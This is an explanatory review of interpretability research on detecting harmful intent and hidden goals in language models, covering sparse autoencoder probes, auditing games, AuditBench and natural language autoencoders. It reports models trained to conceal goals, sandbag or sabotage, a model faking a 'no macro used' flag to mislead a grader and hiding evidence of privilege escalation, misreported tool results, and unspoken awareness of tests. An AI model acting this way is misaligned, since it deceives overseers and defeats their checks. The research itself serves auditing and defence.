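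The training prompts combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, using wordings meant to get round a model's safety training, such as role-play scenarios. They also turned some requests into harmless ones that still looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms. A probe that only recognised alarming words would do badly on them.

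Smith and colleagues compared three kinds of probe. Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's copy of it, zᵢ is the activity of latent i, and the other letters are numbers learned from the labelled prompts:

- Dense linear probe: score = w·x + c, which uses the whole activation.
- Sparse probe: score = v₁z₁ + … + vₖzₖ + c, which uses only k latents.
- Reconstruction probe: score = w·x̂ + c, which uses the whole copy.

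A probe on the SAE's reconstructions helps to show what the SAE loses, though nobody would use one in practice. A linear probe with weights w scores an activation x as w·x = w·x̂ + w·e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e is the reconstruction error. If part of the evidence for harmful intent is only in e, a probe on x̂ cannot use it.

The team expected dense probes to do best on familiar kinds of prompts. They thought sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

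### Results on unfamiliar prompts

The team scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training set. A sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

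Reconstruction probes lost less than 0.003 in AUROC on familiar kinds of prompt. On unfamiliar kinds, they lost 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAEs, so the chance of wrongly ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs discard relevant information, though distortions in the reconstruction may also have contributed to the loss. A developer who tested the reconstruction only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed it.

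The team worried that the comparison was unfair to the SAEs because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and dense probes, so unsuitable training text explains only part of the failure. After this fine-tuning, the reconstruction probe still lost 0.039 on unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs from scratch on chats worked no better, and neither did adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data.

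Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in Gemma, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with 20 latents. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them in a distorted form, as happens in absorption. It may also have latents for accidental patterns that are as clear as its latents for the real concepts, in which case a sparse probe could not reliably select the real ones. They guess that several of these explanations are true, and are now less sure that an ideal SAE would have won the comparison.

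### A wider test on 113 datasets

The harmful-requests task could have been an unlucky choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Because SAEs lose some information, the researchers expected them to do worse when good data were plentiful, so they also tried four difficult conditions:

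- very few training examples, down to two;
- one answer much more common than the other;
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples;
- test data that differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe, and with four other methods, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation score and uses it on new data. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because a method may get the best validation score by luck. SAE probes also brought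 no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced.

Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression under those two conditions. Logistic regression did better on average in both. In one failure on changed data, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. An investigator could easily have believed that this latent represented living rooms in general.

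Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could learn which tokens mattered, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with a weak alternative.

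They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found no statistically significant improvement in newer ones.

Other groups got negative results on different tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering, which here means making a model bring up a chosen concept. Written instructions scored 0.89 out of 2 on average, while amplifying an SAE latent scored only 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to choose the latents, SAEs came close to a common fine-tuning method but still did worse than written instructions. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) suppressed several latents at once to remove hazardous biology knowledge. The side effects were at least as large as those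 of an existing unlearning method.

### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to put less effort into understanding and improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs and related tools such as transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on their main flaws. It turned to other work, including studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, the same year it changed its wider programme.

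Nanda said the harmful-intent result was only one reason for the decision. The others were the failures on other tasks, the growing list of known flaws in SAEs, and the lack of convincing successes. It seems sensible to weigh these together, because a single failure might reflect a badly chosen task. The lack of successes seems harder to explain that way, since researchers had been looking for good uses for some time, and many of them, including this team, wanted SAEs to succeed.

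The same results were very encouraging for linear probes. Smith and colleagues were surprised that such a simple tool handled a seemingly complex property so well, and they expect developers could use probes to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. They also mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected a model's own deception better than SAE probes did.

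### Known and unknown targets

Developers can collect labelled examples of harmful prompts to train a probe, but they can't collect examples of a goal that nobody suspects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can be better for discovering unknown properties even if it is worse than a probe at detecting a known one.

Several researchers raised this objection when the study came out. Tom McGrath, who later co-wrote the paper on features that form circles and other curved shapes, argued on social media that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. Nanda agreed that SAEs remained promising for discovery, but replied that people had also hoped for latents that represent concepts crisply and, ideally, for a complete list of a model's concepts. He said his team had tested those two hopes.

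Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that the experiment tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) themselves. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of its latents might not generalise better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind answered that harmful intent is one of the things developers care about, so a tool justified by its usefulness ought to help detect it. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but he thought the size of the gap meant that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

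Marks seems right that the sparse-probe result cannot show whether the SAE is bad or the concept needs many latents. But Marks's argument doesn't explain why the reconstruction probe did worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, since that probe could use everything in the SAE's reconstruction.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, developed the objection into a general account of when SAEs work. SAEs did worse than other methods when researchers named a concept in advance and then tried to detect, amplify or remove it, but succeeded when researchers used them to find concepts they had not named. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet and, without having to choose a concept to look for beforehand, found a latent for "rabbit" active before the model had written the second line, which ends in that word.

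Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable latent is less of a problem in discovery, because researchers can test the idea it suggests without using the latent again. For example, if a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, researchers can label which headlines are about protests and check whether those drew more readers.

This works well for rejecting false leads but doesn't help find ones that were missed. The harmful-intent experiment is relevant to missed leads even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone browsing Gemma's latents would not have found one that reliably tracked harmful intent, although a linear probe showed that the information was there. About 20 latents together did much better, and noticing any one of them might have been enough to start an investigation. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating a fruitless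 search as reassurance, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to look for leads.

Discovery also depends on the accuracy of the latents' automatic labels. Wu and colleagues tested how well latents detected the concepts their labels described. The average score was 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. When they instead used 144 labelled examples per concept to choose the best latent, the average rose to 0.92, close to a linear probe's 0.94. Many of the SAEs' errors on this test therefore came from poor automatic labels. An investigator searching for an unknown goal would have to rely on those labels alone.

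Developers might try to avoid the problem by training a probe on goals planted by researchers and hoping that it also detects unknown ones. The dense probe's success with unfamiliar jailbreaks gives this idea some support. But those jailbreaks all accompanied a harmful request in the prompt. Two hidden goals might have much less in common than two harmful requests, and the only sign of them might be inside the model.

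### Goals that developers suspect but cannot isolate

Marks thinks only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He places more value on cases in which developers can name the problem but have no data that separates it from good behaviour. For example, a model might tell people what it believes is true, or what it thinks they believe is true. If the people labelling its answers can't tell which it is doing, both kinds of model get the same labels. A probe trained on those labels can't distinguish them, but a person who understood the latents might be able to.

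Marks gives an example from his own work on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. The researchers identified and removed latents related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and is less confident that the method would work on a harder one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

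A realistic search for hidden goals is probably more like the case Marks describes than like a search that starts with no suspicions, because developers already have a list of goals they fear, such as pleasing raters or avoiding oversight. But the only test he offers of whether SAEs help in such a case is the one with the biographies, and a very simple method did well on it.

### Finding flaws in datasets

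SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find problems in their own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They found other formatting differences too, and removed them before training the final probes. They admit that they might never have noticed these differences without the SAE. The SAE therefore contributed to the dense probe's success, since the probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

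Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws in datasets by examining latents. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent was active on ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. In another dataset, they learned from a punctuation latent that AI-written text usually ended with a full stop and human-written text with a space.

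The researchers could also find both flaws with logistic regression, by running it on other text or looking at where it disagreed with the labels. But the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that an ordinary probe gives one overall direction, whereas an SAE can show several separate patterns.

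These are real discoveries, since nobody was looking for question marks or full stops. Finding them was easier than finding a hidden goal would be, because the researchers already had two labelled groups and only had to find which latents differed between them. An investigator with a single suspect model has no such groups unless an earlier version is available for comparison.

SAEs may be more useful before a model acquires a hidden goal. Peng and colleagues describe how Movva and others used SAEs to find what predicts people's choices between AI answers in training data. In some of this data, people often preferred toxic answers. A developer who found such a pattern could correct the data before training a model on it.

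## Anthropic's audits of a model trained to have a hidden goal

Tests on harmful prompts and other known concepts couldn't show whether SAEs help people find a goal that nobody has described to them. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic that included Sam Marks published an experiment in which auditors tried to identify a goal planted in a model. Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), gives the strongest early evidence against the view that interpretability is useless for exposing hidden goals. It gives weaker evidence about how much interpretability added to the auditors' other methods.

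### How the team planted the goal

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI model that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgements. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. The Anthropic team invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes.

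The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented all 52 biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. When tested, the model also exploited the other five, along with new biases introduced only at that stage. Nothing linked these behaviours except the model's belief that reward models favoured them, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They needed this test because the model could instead have learned 47 unrelated habits, with no single goal for an auditor to find.

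At first the model readily admitted its aim, so the team also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### Four teams of auditors

The people who trained the model kept its goal secret from four teams of auditors. The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of them received a sample of its training data. The teams knew something was wrong, but not what. After letting them explore, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked why the model did it and what else it did for the same reason. To win, a team had to explain that the model exploited mistakes in reward models and list the biases.

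Auditors found several clues without looking inside the model. In conversation, it showed many quirks and gave vague reasons for them, such as chocolate adding depth to a dish's flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with a private note about what to leave out, the model sometimes continued the note with a reminder not to mention reward models.

Three teams won. The key step was finding the few training documents that described the biases, because a team could then read the full list of biases or ask the model for it. One researcher on the best-performing team used an SAE to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active latents. One latent was most active on training text about reward-model biases.

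The only team that failed had no access to the training data, and Anthropic calls that access crucial. Every winning team had the data, so no team used interpretability to expose the goal without it. The missing data may not have been the only cause of the failure, since the teams also differed in skill and in their access to the model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a small part of the training data won't always explain what is wrong with a real model. In 2026, AI auditors with English-language explanations of the model's activations did find the root cause without the data, according to a paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

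### Whether the SAE was needed

The researchers first thought the SAE had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and doesn't use the audited model. With the same sentence about concerning behaviours as the query, it found the incriminating documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so the winning team may have found the documents simply by searching for the right topic.

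In a second comparison, the SAE did better than semantic search. If an auditor wants to know why an omelette recipe contains chocolate, semantic search with the recipe as the query finds only other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, SAE latents for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the bias latents on and off and found that these latents caused the model to add the chocolate.

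This seems the most convincing part of the experiment, because an auditor could start from one odd answer without guessing what kind of goal produced it, and an intervention confirmed the cause.

The SAE had an advantage because its training text included the documents about the biases. A developer could get a similar advantage by training an SAE on a sample of the model's own training data, but a goal that arises by accident may not correspond to any particular set of documents. Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

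### A second model with the same goal

Outsiders couldn't examine the altered version of Claude, so in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same goal and released the model. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it.) The team used the same documents about the biases, but a simpler method for training the model to exploit them.

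The Llama replication revealed its hidden goal less often than the original model did. Two tricks that avoid the model's usual role as an assistant sometimes worked on the original. When auditors made it write the user's next message, 1.2% of the messages revealed information about the biases. When they made it continue a passage that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the continuations did. At that rate, ten independent continuations would have about a 70% chance of including at least one that revealed such information. Both tricks almost always failed on the Llama model after the researchers had trained it to resist questioning.

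Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the unaltered Llama, without the documents. They added up each latent's activation on a marker that opens the assistant's turn, over many prompts, and looked at the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of them was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film, telling users to vote or adding needless decimal places. It was also active on the documents that described the biases.

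An auditor might still have overlooked this latent. In the unaltered Llama, it had several meanings and was mostly active on chemistry and other technical subjects, so its label would probably have sounded harmless. The auditor would also have had to see what connected films, voting and decimal places. The researchers knew about the biases when they examined the latent, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. The result does weaken one objection to the original experiment, since an SAE without special training text had a latent that tracked the behaviour.

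### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start fresh each time, which lets researchers measure how often it succeeds with different tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

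Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. But the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may overstate how well it would do on other models. A different agent, which only held conversations, found 7 out of 10 behaviours planted in other test models. It collected many suspicious transcripts, which people then had to review.

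Auditors can sometimes catch a misbehaving model just by reading such transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, without training them to hide it. They then asked a colleague to tell these apart from two harmless versions with the help of an automated auditor. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The colleague identified all three within two hours by reading the automated auditor's most alarming transcripts, and cleared both harmless models. The automated auditor had flagged the evidence in individual transcripts, but lost it when summarising about 2,100 of them.

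Auditing is much harder when a model conceals what it is doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, to simulate models that hide their abilities. Auditors could test the models' behaviour, examine their internals or train them further, but couldn't reliably identify which were underperforming.

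### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to programming problems. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that gave nothing away or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. They trained one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method, making 56 in total.

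Without the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests, and models trained on conversations confessed in about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

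Five of the tools used the target's internals. One was an SAE. Another was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into likely next words. A third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two steered the target, one towards honesty and one towards confessing. The best black-box tools used a second AI model to write many varied inputs for the target and gave the agent all the results.

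| Tool, in addition to chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the target | no | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words supplied | no | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | yes | 22.3% |
| Average of all five internal tools | yes | about 35% |

The last figure follows from the paper's averages for the four kinds of model. Honesty steering lowers it, and the other four internal tools average 38 or 39%, slightly better than chat alone.

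The internal tools helped most on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations. This last group was the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat on it by more than about two percentage points.

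Some individual results were much better, such as those for a model that argued against AI regulation when specific laws came up. In the easiest version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles. The SAE showed latents for AI governance and regulation, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 runs, so an auditor didn't need to look inside the model to find this behaviour.

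Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the auditor. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracles all worked on activations from 50 general prompts, which presumably didn't trigger the behaviour. If so, a larger SAE dictionary would not have helped. The auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that made the model write user messages. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic researchers, so it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

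### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent by asking another language model whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs where they could ask the target to continue raw text, they never did. Tools also distracted them. A target steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Finally, agents failed to understand useful evidence. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions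 about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the solutions were real.

Black-box tools had the same problems, so the gap is not limited to interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool presents its results to matter less as agents improve. That seems plausible, since Haiku 4.5 was a weak investigator even by the standards of early 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the output of the SAE and the oracles heavily before an agent could use it. Developers would not have learned any of this from the scores they usually report for such tools, like the label scores that Heap and colleagues examined.

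These success rates can replace the invented detection rates in the earlier example, where one model in ten has a hidden goal and the auditor raises no false alarms. If the auditor detects 58% of hidden goals, the rate for the best AuditBench tool, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 4.5%. At 22%, the average for the hardest models, the probability falls only to 8%. The assumption of no false alarms is generous, because AuditBench contains no harmless models and its agent always makes ten guesses. Treutlein and colleagues' test included only two harmless models.

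### Planted goals and natural ones

A goal that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small, easily read part of its representations. A goal that emerged gradually during long and varied training might leave a fainter, more scattered trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models of about a billion parameters three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. The choice of method still made a large difference to how easily interpretability tools could detect the quirk.

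The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the data that the developers had originally used to teach the model people's preferences. Activation oracles led to a correct identification for these models only 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the directly trained models. The rate was 16.3% for new models that learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers. The researchers suggest that the usual training data for planting a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves a mark that tools can detect. They found little valid signal from SAEs, so they left them out of their main results.

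The best results in this study also depended on comparing the altered model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues warn that many frontier models have no such version. Their models were tiny and the quirks innocuous, so the exact rates may not hold for a large model with a dangerous goal. But the differences between training methods are a good reason not to treat success on one planted goal as a general detection rate.

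Planting a goal can also make it artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting often damages a model's other abilities. In one published collection, the altered models' reasoning about everyday problems differed so much in quality from the original's that a judge could easily tell them apart. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An intact model with a natural goal might therefore be easier to interpret in some respects than a damaged one with a planted goal. Because planted goals can be either easier or harder to find than natural ones, a success rate on planted goals isn't a reliable upper limit for natural ones.

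In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched language models for unexpected behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into them, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. AI agents had to predict the effect of each edit. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than those that only read the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that current tools give auditing agents no clear gains, though it predicts that a model would struggle to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with a range of tools.

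Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a goal. The models in Karvonen and colleagues' study also had not learned to conceal anything, so the transcript may already have contained most of the useful evidence. Interpretability has more to add when a model hides its reasons, as the altered Claude did with its chocolate omelettes, but so far researchers have had to create nearly all the models they can test this on.

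## Reading Claude Opus 4.6's activations as English text

Both human investigators and AI agents have trouble interpreting SAE latents. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method, natural language autoencoders (NLAs), that describes activations in English without a dictionary of latents to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports using NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and on the altered Claude that secretly aims to please reward models. NLAs exposed that planted goal in conditions where SAEs did not help. But they also produce many false statements, worded as confidently as the true ones.

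### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the activation itself goes in where the numbers for one token of the prompt would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned matrix and offset convert its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

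Let h be the activation, scaled to length 1, z the text and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

This corresponds to the SAE's reconstruction error, but with a few paragraphs of English in place of a list of active latents. Researchers score both by the fraction of variance explained.

Untrained copies of the model write nonsense because they have never received a middle-layer activation as input. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be thinking at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this stage, an NLA typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance.

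Reinforcement learning then improves the text. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each description. If three descriptions leave errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to estimate activations better from the verbalizer's descriptions. The finished NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

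The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The summaries prevent this, together with a penalty when the verbalizer's writing drifts too far from how it wrote after training on them. To check for a private code between the two models, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

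### Findings from audits of Claude models

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

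The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is the most convincing of the audit findings, because the data independently confirmed the explanation and nobody had known beforehand what to ask about. But the cause was a bug, which the model had no reason to conceal.

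In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and was relying on that answer. Words about deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had relied on its own earlier answer. Latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and influenced the reported answer more than the tool's result did.

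Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, provided a case closer to a hidden goal. During training, it was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The explanations described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two similar findings by Anthropic. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, which the explanations described as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the explanations referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the output had mentioned.

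A careful reader might have guessed the motive in both Mythos cases, because the false flag and the missing evidence were visible in what the model did. The Opus 4.8 finding is harder to get by any other method, which also makes it harder to confirm.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

If a model with a hidden goal can recognise a test, it can behave well until the test is over. Developers usually notice that a model has recognised a test only when the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this recognition in Opus 4.6 by generating an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript. An AI grader marked any explanation that referred to a test, and one marked explanation was enough to flag the transcript. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

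Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives some of the resulting rates, and the paper gives the one for Claude Code:

| Source of transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real use of claude.ai | under 1% |

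Both of the flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations. Ten of the 16 tests had more than 5% of their transcripts flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. In a test that gave the model the chance to blackmail an engineer, one explanation contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but the model's written reasoning contained nothing similar.

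The percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sampled from each transcript. With 50 tokens, and if mentions of a test were scattered independently, only about 0.6% of explanations would need to contain one to produce a 26% rate. With 200 tokens, the rate would rise to about 70%. The method can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than contained such statements, partly because the 50 tokens seldom included the relevant passage of a long answer. Even the explanations for neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare one condition with another.

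Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked the NLA by changing things that should affect that belief. The first check was the comparison with real use. For the second, they took the difference between activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. For the third, they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone with puzzling lab results. The rates moved as predicted each time, although several of the shifts in the third check were small enough to be noise.

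Šekrst and Geld, who criticise NLAs on philosophical grounds, reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have moved the same way. This is a good objection to the first and third checks but a weaker one to the second, because the researchers derived that direction from a statement about testing and not from a difference in format. Even so, the second check shows only that the NLA responds to the idea of testing, which a model can represent without believing it is being tested.

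### Exposing the planted goal without its training data

In Anthropic's original auditing game, every winning team had access to the altered model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied the agent's tools. They trained an NLA and a new SAE on ordinary text without the documents about reward-model biases. To win, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited known mistakes in reward models.

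Without the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for the model's answer and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". In a separate test, some explanations mentioned the invented Oxford study described in the training documents. The SAE showed latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

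This is better evidence for interpretability than the 2025 game, because the agent could not have won by searching for incriminating documents. But the task was easier than a real audit, partly because the researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to choose.

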